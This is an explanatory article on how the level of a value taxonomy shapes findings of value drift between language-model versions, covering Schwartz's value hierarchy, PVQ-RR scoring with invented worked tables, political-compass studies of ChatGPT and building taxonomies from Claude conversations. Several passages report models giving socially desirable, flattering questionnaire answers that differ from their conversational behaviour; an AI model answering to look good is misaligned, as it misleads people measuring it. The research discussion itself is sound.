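# Taxonomy level in studies of language-model values and its effect on findings of value drift

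## Value taxonomies, their levels, and what counts as drift

A value taxonomy is a list of values arranged in levels, from a few broad categories such as "care for others" down to hundreds or thousands of specific values such as "elderly welfare". To describe a large language model, researchers match its answers to values in the taxonomy and count or score the results. They can then repeat the measurement on a new version of the model and look for differences. What they find can depend on the level they use, because two versions may look the same on the broad categories but quite different on the specific values.

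### What a model's expressed values are

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. People ask chatbots many such questions, which have no single right answer, and any useful reply favours some considerations over others. In the paper's example, a user complains that their job does not match the role they expected. The model may suggest reshaping the role, which puts weight on personal agency, or using the mismatch to learn new skills, which puts weight on professional growth. The paper identifies values from what the model writes and makes no claim about the model's inner properties.

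An expressed value is a consideration about what is good or important that a model's answer states or shows. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological tests to models, similarly treats a test result as a description of a systematic pattern in the responses, without implying a psychological state. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further and treats values as hidden positions that underlie the answers, but it still measures the stance expressed in the text on a topic. The disagreement hardly matters for comparing versions of a model, because if someone gets different career advice after an update, the advice has changed on either view.

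Researchers have two main ways of measuring expressed values. The older one is the questionnaire, in which the researcher gives the model items written for people and converts its answers into scores. Ye and colleagues found that the most widely used questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values; others come from cross-national surveys or from political science. Researchers can give every version of a model the same items, and many questionnaires have human scores for comparison. But models tend to give the answers that look good, and Ye and colleagues report that the values measured by a questionnaire often differ from those expressed in open-ended conversation.

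The other way starts from conversations. A labeller, which can be a person or a model, decides which values the answers in many conversations express, and the result is a set of frequencies. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Claude.ai, kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than for facts, and had a Claude model name the values in each. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of them and "transparency" in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. This method is much closer to what users encounter, but it requires a model that people already use, and the frequencies depend partly on what those people ask about. The researchers also concede that a Claude model labelling Claude's answers may be predisposed to find helpfulness in them.

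A score and a frequency are different quantities. A model could rate equality as very important on a questionnaire but seldom mention it in conversation, because most users ask for help with tasks such as writing an email. Some designs fall between a questionnaire and ordinary conversation, with fixed questions that the model answers in its own words. Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 such questions on 11 topics, repeating each question five times, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

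### Levels, and where the lists come from

A value taxonomy groups specific values, called child values, under broader ones, called parent values. "Coarse" and "fine" are relative terms for its levels. *Values in the Wild* groups 3,307 individual values into 266 categories, then into 26 and finally 5, so its 26 categories are coarse compared with the 266 but fine compared with the 5.

*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that thousands of values are unwieldy to compare one by one. A handful of categories, however, merges values that users would want to keep apart. Huang and colleagues found several forms of autonomy, including "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in teaching. If a model came to respect patients' autonomy more and students' autonomy less, a single category for autonomy would show no clear trend.

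Researchers build these lists in two directions. A top-down list begins with a theory. For *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, experts drew on Schwartz and three earlier thinkers, including the psychologist Abraham Maslow. They arranged 158 specific values in four levels under three headings, which run from material needs through social order to spiritual aspirations. One part of the hierarchy in *VALUEFLOW* (2026) follows Schwartz alone, with broad dimensions at the top, values such as benevolence and universalism in the middle, and concrete items such as "Benevolence: Caring" at the bottom. Theories differ in how many levels they supply. *VALUEFLOW* also presents the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic moral duties as a flat list, so an analyst using them has no choice of level.

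A bottom-up list is built from data. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) extracted specific values, such as "Perseverance in Love", from dilemmas that people had posted online and grouped them into broader categories through four levels. The top level has four categories: achievement and impact, benevolence and connection, security and stability, and exploration and growth. These resemble Schwartz's broad categories quite closely, so bottom-up and top-down methods can produce similar categories.

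The bottom-up and top-down taxonomies differ at lower levels. Huang and colleagues found that practical and epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge and reasoning) made up more than half of the values Claude expressed, but few of the theories of human values they examined had a place for something like "logical coherence". An analyst who uses one of those theories to measure a chatbot may have no category for much of its behaviour, and so may miss changes in it. The bottom-up list avoids this gap, but it depends on the conversations, the labeller and the grouping decisions, so a different sample would have produced a somewhat different list, whereas the top-down list stays the same from one study to the next.

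### Version comparisons and value drift

A version comparison measures two releases of a model in the same way and compares the results. Researchers first need to know which release they are testing, which is difficult because companies often update commercial models without telling users. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers fix each version by its dated identifier. A product name alone does not identify a version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

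The next difficulty is noise, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, and the same version will sometimes answer the same question differently. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023 and also asked the same version the same questions again. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the repeated answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A similar rate of disagreement between two versions would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

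Value drift is a change in expressed values, between versions or over time, that exceeds measurement error at a stated level of description. Bhatia and colleagues use the term more loosely, for shifts in expressed values during training, and measure it as the simple difference between two saved copies of a model. The definition here requires the change to exceed measurement error because otherwise every comparison would show drift, and it requires a stated level because two analysts describing the same answers at different levels can correctly reach opposite conclusions.

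Two versions of a model might give different advice to users who have inherited a small sum. The older version tends to suggest helping a sister with her rent or saving for a parent's care, while the newer one tends to suggest a charity that distributes malaria nets. Over many such conversations, the two appeal to the good of other people equally often. A labeller who has only the category "care for others" therefore records no difference, but one who separates care for people close to the user from care for everyone records a large one, because the first has fallen and the second has risen by the same amount. This is a within-category change, meaning that the mix of child values shifts, whether or not the parent's total moves. Schwartz's theory makes the same distinction, calling care for people close to us benevolence and care for everyone universalism.

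In one experiment in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-3B, on the Alpaca instruction dataset and tracked its answers on immigration. The probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, so the model took a side about as often as before. But the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15, so opposition fell by about as much. An analyst who measured only neutrality would have reported no drift.

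### ChatGPT on the Political Compass

The best-known published example is "Turning right?", a study of political positions by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. They gave the Political Compass Test to versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test is a 62-item online questionnaire that places each respondent on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from authoritarian to libertarian, which together divide the chart into four quadrants. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced them several times.

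The study's design accounted for some of the noise. According to *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, 2025), the researchers collected 3,000 responses from each model, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, and left the randomness at its default setting so that the answers would resemble what ordinary users see. They also submitted the questions from three accounts, in case the model treated users differently.

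All the versions fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the newer ones were clearly further to the right than the older ones. *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) quotes the researchers calling the tilt "significant". With thousands of responses, even a small shift will pass a statistical test, so "significant" here means that the shift is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large. The cause is even less clear. Desmarais lists changes in the training data, user interactions and updates to the chatbot among the researchers' possible explanations, but Hedrih quotes the conclusion that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets".

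On the compass, the quadrant is the coarse level and the position on each scale is the finer one. "ChatGPT is still on the libertarian left" and "ChatGPT has moved right" are both correct, because a model that starts far from the dividing line can move a long way without leaving its quadrant. In the inheritance example, by contrast, the coarse level hid two opposite movements that cancelled out. The quadrant is also a poor way to tell models apart. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) audited 26 models and found almost all of them in the libertarian-left quadrant. Cancellation can still happen within a scale, since each scale combines the answers to many items and a model could move left on some and right on others and end up where it began.

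Two later studies had similar results. Aksoy and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 over 4,000 answers and found the newer models less left-leaning, though still biased and inclined to progressive personality profiles. Every week for 36 weeks, *Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions about real regulatory changes. The answers stayed generally neutral, with a small and growing shift to the right that often coincided with new releases.

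How far these results apply to everyday use is disputed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* objects that tests such as the Political Compass rely on multiple-choice questions and cover only a small part of what people do with a chatbot. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the matter, but independent researchers have raised more serious problems. Ye and colleagues cite work in which political scores moved substantially when only the response format changed, and other work in which survey answers became statistically random after a correction for the order of the options. A shift between two versions of a model could therefore come from a change in how they handle multiple-choice questions. This is less of a concern for the weekly study because it used questions about actual policy, and its agreement with the older result makes it more likely that the shift is real, at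 least in direction.

To determine whether a new model version's values have changed, an analyst must first choose or build a taxonomy with levels fine enough to register the changes that would matter. The analyst then calculates the change at each level, checks whether the measuring method could have produced it, and tests whether the remaining change is larger than noise or small enough to count as no change. The analyst next interprets the result, partly by comparing it with published findings, and then reports each finding with the level at which it holds.

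## Choosing how many Schwartz values to measure

Schwartz's theory divides human values into 4, 10 or 19 categories, and one set of questionnaire answers can give scores at all three levels. Narrower categories show more detail but are harder to measure because each is scored from fewer questions. Psychologists developed all three divisions for people, not language models.

### The circle of values

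Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Earlier psychologists had also drawn up lists of values, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) call more or less arbitrary. Schwartz's innovation was to explain how values relate to one another by arranging them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, are compatible, so a person can pursue both in one action. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict. The theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the distances between them.

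In 1992 Schwartz divided the circle into ten basic values, which fall into four higher-order values that form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (readiness for new ideas and experiences) opposes conservation (order, self-restriction and avoiding change). Self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) opposes self-transcendence (looking beyond one's own interests for the sake of others).

Twenty years later, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 refined values. Schwartz and colleagues looked for basic values whose definitions had several parts and checked whether those parts separated in earlier data from 83 countries. They then tested the new list on 6,059 people in 10 countries. The table follows Schwartz and Cieciuch's version of the hierarchy.

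| Higher-order value | Basic value | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring (devotion to the welfare of one's own group); dependability (being a reliable member of it) |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern (equality and justice for all); nature (preserving the environment); tolerance (accepting people who are different) |
| Conservation | Conformity | Rules (obeying laws and obligations); interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
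| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security | Societal (a stable society); personal (safety in one's surroundings) |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance (control over people); resources (control through wealth) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thought (freedom to develop one's ideas); action (freedom to decide what to do) |
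| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | None | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Between self-transcendence and conservation | None | Humility (recognising one's insignificance) |

Moving from 10 values to 19 adds detail to only six of the basic values. Achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition each have a single refined value, so the finer level adds little for an analyst who cares mainly about those four.

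When a basic value divides into narrower ones, these can differ in what they predict. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. People who valued societal security were more likely to expect immigration to have bad consequences, but personal security did not predict their views. A single security score would not have shown whether people feared for their country or for themselves.

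### Values on the boundaries

Hedonism, face and humility do not belong clearly to one higher-order value. Hedonism shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement, but Schwartz and colleagues note that it was closer to openness in about two-thirds of samples. Face is close to power because prestige helps people control others, and close to security because a good public image protects them from shame. Humility may come from concern for others or from compliance with social expectations, so it falls between self-transcendence and conservation.

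Face and humility have no parent among the ten basic values. Face was part of the original definition of power. Some questions meant to measure tradition turned out to measure humility, although humility was not in the definition of tradition. An analyst who converts 19 scores into 10 must therefore leave these two out or count face under power and humility under tradition.

Researchers differ in how they classify face and humility, which are boundary cases. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* counts face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study of how chatbots affect their users' values, left both out of the higher-order scores. When they then counted face as conservation and humility as self-transcendence, their main measure was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.985.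 The placement may still matter when comparing two model versions, because the difference between them may be small. The analyst should choose a rule before looking at the results and use it for both versions.

Schwartz regarded the circle as a continuum, so none of the three divisions is the correct one. He wrote in 1992 that "Our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Schwartz and Cieciuch compare it to a colour wheel and advise researchers to divide it according to their goal and the precision they need. Some use only two halves, such as values with a personal focus and values with a social focus. Researchers can also divide one part of the circle finely and leave the rest broad, which would suit an analyst who suspects that an update has changed how a model talks about the environment but is not particularly concerned about power or tradition. The order of the circle still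 limits which values can be combined, since a category containing both stimulation and security would add up two values that usually conflict.

### What each questionnaire can measure

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Four of the six options express some similarity because people tend to find most values desirable, so the scale has to separate degrees of agreement.

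The length of the PVQ limits how many values a study can measure separately. The 21-item version, PVQ-21, is part of the European Social Survey. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that it can distinguish only 7 of the 10 basic values, so researchers have to merge some neighbouring values. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* combined tradition and conformity and used nine scales. The 40-item version, PVQ-40, measures all ten values.

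The 57-item PVQ-RR has three items for each of the 19 refined values. Researchers can measure some of these values using older data, as *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) did with PVQ-40 answers from 13 countries. But the PVQ-40 has no items on face and only one on tolerance, so it cannot measure all 19.

An analyst can combine narrow scores into broad ones later but cannot split a broad score that came from too few items. A short questionnaire saves human respondents time and prevents fatigue. A language model does not get tired, and the 57 short questions in the PVQ-RR cost very little to run, so there is seldom a good reason to give a model a shorter questionnaire.

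### From ratings to scores

Scoring the PVQ-RR takes four steps:

1. Record the model's rating, from 1 to 6, for each of the 57 items.
2. Average the three ratings for each refined value.
3. Average all 57 ratings and subtract the result from each value's average. The difference is the centred score.
4. For a basic or higher-order value, average the centred scores of the refined values under it.

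The third step, centring, is necessary because respondents use the scale differently. As Rahman and colleagues point out, someone who rates every item 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3. A new version of a model may simply rate every item higher, and without centring that would look like a rise in all 19 values.

In an invented example, the older version of a model averages 4.00 over all 57 items, and the newer version, which is more agreeable, averages 4.33. Their ratings for the five refined values under self-transcendence are as follows.

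| Refined value | Older: average rating | Older: centred | Newer: average rating | Newer: centred | Change in centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 5.67 | 1.67 | 5.33 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 5.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Universalism: concern | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.67 | 1.33 | +0.33 |
| Universalism: nature | 4.67 | 0.67 | 6.00 | 1.67 | +1.00 |
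| Universalism: tolerance | 5.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

The average of the five centred scores is 1.20 for both versions, so self-transcendence has not changed. Among the basic values, benevolence has fallen from 1.50 to 1.00 and universalism has risen from 1.00 to 1.33. Among the refined values, nature accounts for most of the rise in universalism, and tolerance has fallen.

The boundary rule can also change whether the coarse level shows drift. Suppose humility falls from −0.33 to −1.33. If the analyst counts humility as part of self-transcendence, the higher-order score for self-transcendence drops slightly, from 0.94 to 0.78.

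Centring can lower a value's score even when the model's ratings for it stay the same. This happened in the rows for dependability and tolerance, where the centred scores fell because the model's ratings for other items rose. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so one value cannot rise without at least one other falling. A centred score can therefore show that tolerance has fallen relative to other values, but not that the model has become less tolerant. Rahman and colleagues publish the uncentred averages alongside the centred ones for this reason, and an analyst comparing versions should do the same.

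### Three studies, three levels

Researchers report PVQ-RR results at different levels of the taxonomy. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and analysed all 19 values. They could see, for example, that GPT-4 ranked dominance over other people last when they asked it to answer as a person with a particular value. A single self-enhancement score would have combined dominance with achievement, which is much more socially acceptable.

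Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave the same questionnaire to seven models but describe Schwartz's theory as having ten values. They asked the models to answer as hundreds of people with randomly chosen characteristics, such as age, religion and occupation, and found that many answers hardly changed. For three models, they also measured the effect of each characteristic. The imagined person's religion had a large effect on the average score for tradition, which ranged from 2.48 for people with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, but only a small effect on universalism.

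Measuring 19 values would barely change the result for tradition, which remains a single value. It might change the result for universalism, which splits into concern, nature and tolerance, because the small overall effect could come from opposite movements in these three that partly cancel out.

Rahman and colleagues reported only the four higher-order values because their design left them little choice. They wanted to know whether talking to a chatbot about someone else's dilemma changes a person's own priorities, so 200 American adults answered a values questionnaire three times in about half an hour. To avoid repeating questions, the researchers split the PVQ-RR into three 19-item forms, each with one item per refined value. A single item is a weak basis for measuring a value, and nobody had validated such forms, so the researchers tested them on 100 other people. Higher-order scores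 from the short forms correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the full questionnaire. This justified reporting the four higher-order values but did not establish whether the short forms could measure the 19 refined values.

In one study, a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini moved people towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with reading a fixed text written by AI. The effect had almost disappeared by the next task. Most of it came from self-enhancement, which the study treated as a single category combining achievement, dominance and resources. A chatbot that makes people value control over others might be more worrying than one that makes them value success, but the published analysis cannot separate the two.

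### Reliability and detail

Psychologists usually check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which normally ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Schwartz and Cieciuch looked for an alpha above 0.70 for the higher-order values but accepted 0.60 for the refined values, because each has only three items. Across 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, 15 of the 19 refined values were reliable in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 9,590 people and concluded that the Chinese version measures both the 19 refined and the 4 higher-order values consistently.

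The broad scores are still the more reliable ones. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alpha for the 19 values ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* gives 0.81 to 0.90 for the four higher-order values. These are different samples, so the exact gap means little, but arithmetic predicts a gap of this kind. If a scale has *k* items of equal variance and the average correlation between them is *r*, then

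alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three items with an average correlation of 0.35 have an alpha of 0.62. Fifteen items with an average correlation of only 0.25 have an alpha of 0.83, because the errors in individual items cancel out more completely when there are more items.

Broad values are not always measured more reliably than narrow ones. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the low reliability of some of the original ten values to the variety of their items. Tradition was the least reliable because its questions mixed respect for custom with humility. With the same number of items, a narrow value should be easier to measure than a broad one. The 19 values are measured less reliably than the 4 broader ones mainly because researchers limited each to three items to keep the questionnaire from getting too long.

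None of these figures applies to a language model, because alpha describes how answers vary across many people, and a version comparison has only two respondents. Repeating the questionnaire 100 times and averaging the answers removes most of the randomness but adds no new items. If an update changes how the model reads one item, and its rating for that item rises from 3 to 6, then in every repetition the refined value rises by a full point before centring. The higher-order value, with 15 items, rises by only 0.2. An analyst who finds a large change in one refined value should therefore check its three items separately before concluding that the value has changed. If all three have moved in the same direction, the finding is much stronger.

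### Whether the levels exist in language models

Schwartz's divisions are useful for comparing models only if they correspond to something in how models behave. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten basic values inside three small open models. They collected each model's answers to thousands of real user questions and, for each value, separated the answers that expressed it from those that did not. The difference in the model's average internal activity between the two groups gave a direction for that value. They did this with and without an instruction to prioritise the value, and kept the component that the two directions shared.

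They then rotated and rescaled the ten directions to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, and measured the fit with R-squared, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions and with shuffled value labels.

| Model | Values compared | Fit (R²) | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
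| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Fit scores for four and ten values are best compared by their margin over chance, because chance scores are higher with four. Four points are easy to rotate and stretch until they roughly match a target, so even random directions score above 0.5. Han and colleagues describe the four-value fit as strong, and all three models do beat random directions, by 0.06 to 0.15, but the confidence intervals overlap. The models score lower with ten values, but so does chance, so the drop does not show that they lack the finer structure. Only the larger Qwen model clearly beats random directions at that level, although all three clearly beat shuffled labels. The models seem to represent something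 like Schwartz's order, but weakly, and the experiment, which did not test the 19-value set, gives no good reason to prefer four values to ten.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied models' outputs rather than their internals. They gave the PVQ-40 to eight open models and measured how much of the variation in a model's ratings depended on which of the ten values an item was meant to measure. The average was 53%, compared with 23% when they shuffled the value labels among the items 1,000 times to estimate chance. Seven of the eight models exceeded the chance level, so models do tend to give similar ratings to questionnaire items meant to measure the same value.

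The researchers then ran the same test on 520 written responses to real questions, which are closer to ordinary use. Earlier research with human raters had linked many of these responses to particular values. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, and this time the value labels explained no more than chance. Responses linked to benevolence, for example, were about as different from one another as responses picked at random. When people rated how close each response was to their own thinking, the values did explain more than chance, so flaws in the responses don't fully explain the models' result.

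The probability of a response also depends on its length and phrasing, which may have hidden some of the structure. Even so, the large contrast with the questionnaire suggests that a model's benevolence score summarises its questionnaire answers fairly well but may summarise its advice poorly.

### Whether a human questionnaire suits a model

Schwartz derived his values from the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of social life and the survival of groups. A language model will rate how similar it is to a person who enjoys life's pleasures, but it has no body, so it is unclear what that rating means.

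Song and colleagues object more specifically that the questions reveal what they measure. When asked which value an item was about, models did well on the PVQ-40 (0.69, where 1 is perfect) and very badly on the written responses (0.09). A model that recognises questions about benevolence can give the answer that sounds good to all of them. To test this explanation, they rewrote the items to make the values less obvious. The share of variation that the values explained fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed the drop and it was not statistically significant. The evidence that wording produces the pattern is therefore suggestive at best for the PVQ, although it was much clearer for a personality questionnaire in the same study.

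One of their experiments in effect compared model versions, testing four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Scores for socially desirable values on the questionnaire rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. When measured by the probabilities of the written responses, the same values rose in 7 comparisons and fell in 5, and across all ten values the two sets of changes were almost unrelated. An analyst using only the questionnaire would have correctly reported that the answers had become more benevolent, but would have been wrong to expect the same change in conversation.

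When Rozen and colleagues gave models plain instructions, the answers did not reproduce the circle of values that Schwartz found in people. The researchers concluded that a model is not an individual with a coherent set of priorities. They then told the models to answer as a person who held one particular value, such as protecting the environment, and did this for each of the 19 values. The answers then matched human data much more closely. For Gemini Pro, the squared distance from the human arrangement fell from 0.87 to 0.11. The models rated values near the chosen one on the circle high and values on the far side low, even though the instruction mentioned only one value.

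This shows that models have learned how human values relate to one another, even when those values are divided into 19. That is useful to researchers who want models to imitate a population, but less useful for comparing versions of a model, since those comparisons usually examine how a model answers when nobody has told it whom to imitate.

Lee and colleagues found that the models' average answers to the PVQ-RR correlated at 0.99 or higher when one set of 200 imagined people was replaced with another. The order of a model's values was also almost the same with imagined people as with no persona. The answers are therefore repeatable, which matters most for comparing versions, because an analyst can only detect a change if the answers are otherwise stable. Repeatable answers may still not predict behaviour, because a model could recognise the questions and give the same flattering answers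 every time.

The questionnaire is still worth using, as long as the analyst reports any change as a change in questionnaire answers and looks for the same change in ordinary conversations. A labeller can also apply Schwartz's categories without the questionnaire, by sorting a model's everyday answers into the 19 values. This avoids the questionnaire's telltale wording, but labellers sometimes misidentify these values in text. Labelling would also miss values that Schwartz's theory doesn't include, such as the logical coherence that Huang and colleagues found in Claude's answers.

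## Building a value taxonomy from real conversations

Analysts can measure values that Schwartz's theory leaves out by building a list from a model's own conversations. The most detailed published example is the taxonomy of 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild*. Huang and colleagues had a language model name the values in each conversation, then grouped the names by meaning. Choices in naming and grouping affect which changes between model versions an analyst can detect with the taxonomy.

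### From conversations to labels

The researchers sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many conversations give a model little room to express values, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first rated how subjective each one was on a four-point scale. Asking for the capital of France is level 1, or purely objective. Debugging a function is level 2, because the code must work but there are several ways to fix it. The filter kept only conversations where a good answer depends on the person asking, such as planning a trip to Italy (level 3) or deciding whether to become a vegetarian (level 4). This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

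In samples from the following weeks, the filter kept 43% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% of those with Claude 3 Opus, which people often used for academic papers and fiction. If a new version attracts different users, the filter will therefore keep a different mix of conversations, and the values found in them may change for that reason alone.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each remaining conversation. Following a prompt, it looked for places where the assistant had supported the user's values, promoted values through its own choices, raised considerations that the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then summarised each value in one to four words. It had no preset list of values and could answer "none".

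Huang and colleagues illustrate this step with conversations from a public dataset. In one, a user asks for proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant answers that scholars disagree and suggests consulting one. The labels were "epistemic humility" (recognising the limits of one's knowledge), "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, the assistant shortens product titles for an online shop, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Conversations in the main sample had four labels on average, and 1.4% had none.

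The second example shows how broad this idea of a value is. When the researchers asked only for values that the assistant had explicitly stated, they found none in the conversation about product titles. They counted ordinary helpfulness and professionalism anyway, because these make up so much of what Claude expresses. An analyst who excluded routine competence would get a much shorter list with a larger proportion of moral and social values. It can also be unclear whose values a label describes. If a user asks for a prayer, the labeller may record "religious devotion", although Claude is only writing what the user requested.

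To protect users' privacy, the system discarded any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so even the finest level of the taxonomy leaves out the rarest values. A value that a new model version has just begun to express could disappear at this step.

### From labels to categories

Free labelling produces many near-synonyms, such as "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision". Huang and colleagues organised the labels with an algorithm that builds the taxonomy from the bottom up, one level at a time. To build each level, it goes through six steps:

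1. **Embedding.** A small language model converts each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Labels with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they can be treated as points that lie close together.
2. **Neighbourhoods.** A method called *k*-means divides the points into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle.
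3. **Candidate parents.** For each neighbourhood, the algorithm proposes broader categories. It also takes into account nearby labels from outside the neighbourhood, which helps with labels on a border.
4. **Deduplication.** Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the proposals from all neighbourhoods, removes duplicates and makes the remaining categories more distinct.
5. **Assignment.** Each label goes to the parent that suits it best. Random sampling at this step keeps the order of the options from influencing the choice.
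6. **Renaming.** The algorithm rewrites each parent's name and description to fit the labels that it actually received.

The new categories then went through the same steps to produce the next level. When the hierarchy was complete, the researchers reviewed every category by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

The algorithm can place a label under a parent that it proposed for a different neighbourhood, so the final categories depend on a language model's judgement as well as on distances between embeddings. Both *k*-means and language models usually involve some randomness, so a second run on the same labels would probably give slightly different categories.

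The analyst has to choose the number of levels and the number of top categories before the algorithm starts. If the taxonomy has *B* values at the bottom, *T* categories at the top and *L* levels in total, the number of categories at each level should be *r* times the number at the level below, where

*r* = (*T* / *B*)^(1/(*L* − 1)).

Huang and colleagues asked for five top categories and four levels. With 3,307 values at the bottom, *r* is the cube root of 5/3,307, or about 0.115. The formula implies about 380 categories at the second level and 44 at the third, but the finished taxonomy has 266 and 26. The table compares this taxonomy with a hierarchy of user tasks that the same team grouped in the same way, and with the framework of everyday dilemmas in *Growth First, Care Second?*, which uses the same formula.

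| What the hierarchy groups | Items at the bottom | Sizes implied by the formula | Sizes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values expressed by Claude | 3,307 | 380, 44, 5 | 266, 26, 5 |
| Tasks requested by Claude's users | 6,745 | 450, 30 | 458, 30 |
| Values in everyday dilemmas | 2,288 | 276, 33, 4 | 175, 33, 4 |

The formula evidently sets targets that the later steps can miss. Deduplication is the most likely reason for the shortfall among Claude's values, because many value names overlap. Tasks are easier to tell apart, which may be why their hierarchy ended up close to its target. The shortfall makes the value taxonomy coarser than planned, with an average of 12 values in each second-level category instead of the roughly 9 that the formula implies.

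The top level has exactly as many categories as the researchers requested, so the number five is not a discovery about the values in Claude's answers. If they had requested ten, the formula would have implied levels of 478, 69 and 10 categories, changing the middle levels too. With five top categories and only three levels, the single middle level would have had about 129 categories. An analyst who finds no change across the five categories can test whether that result depends on these settings by rebuilding the hierarchy with different ones, without labelling the conversations again.

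### The five broad categories

The top level of the taxonomy is as follows.

| Category | Share of value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well, including quality, efficiency and use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Acquiring, organising and checking knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community welfare and respect for other cultures |
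| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and the ethical treatment of people and information |
| Personal | 11.1% | Individual growth, self-expression and psychological wellbeing |

These figures are shares of all the value labels in the sample. The paper defines them this way, but in a web post about the same study, Huang and colleagues caption the figures for the five categories as percentages of the conversations that included them. The paper's definition must be right, because the figures add up to 100%. Percentages of conversations would add up to 100% only if the labels in each conversation all belonged to one category, and a typical conversation has four labels.

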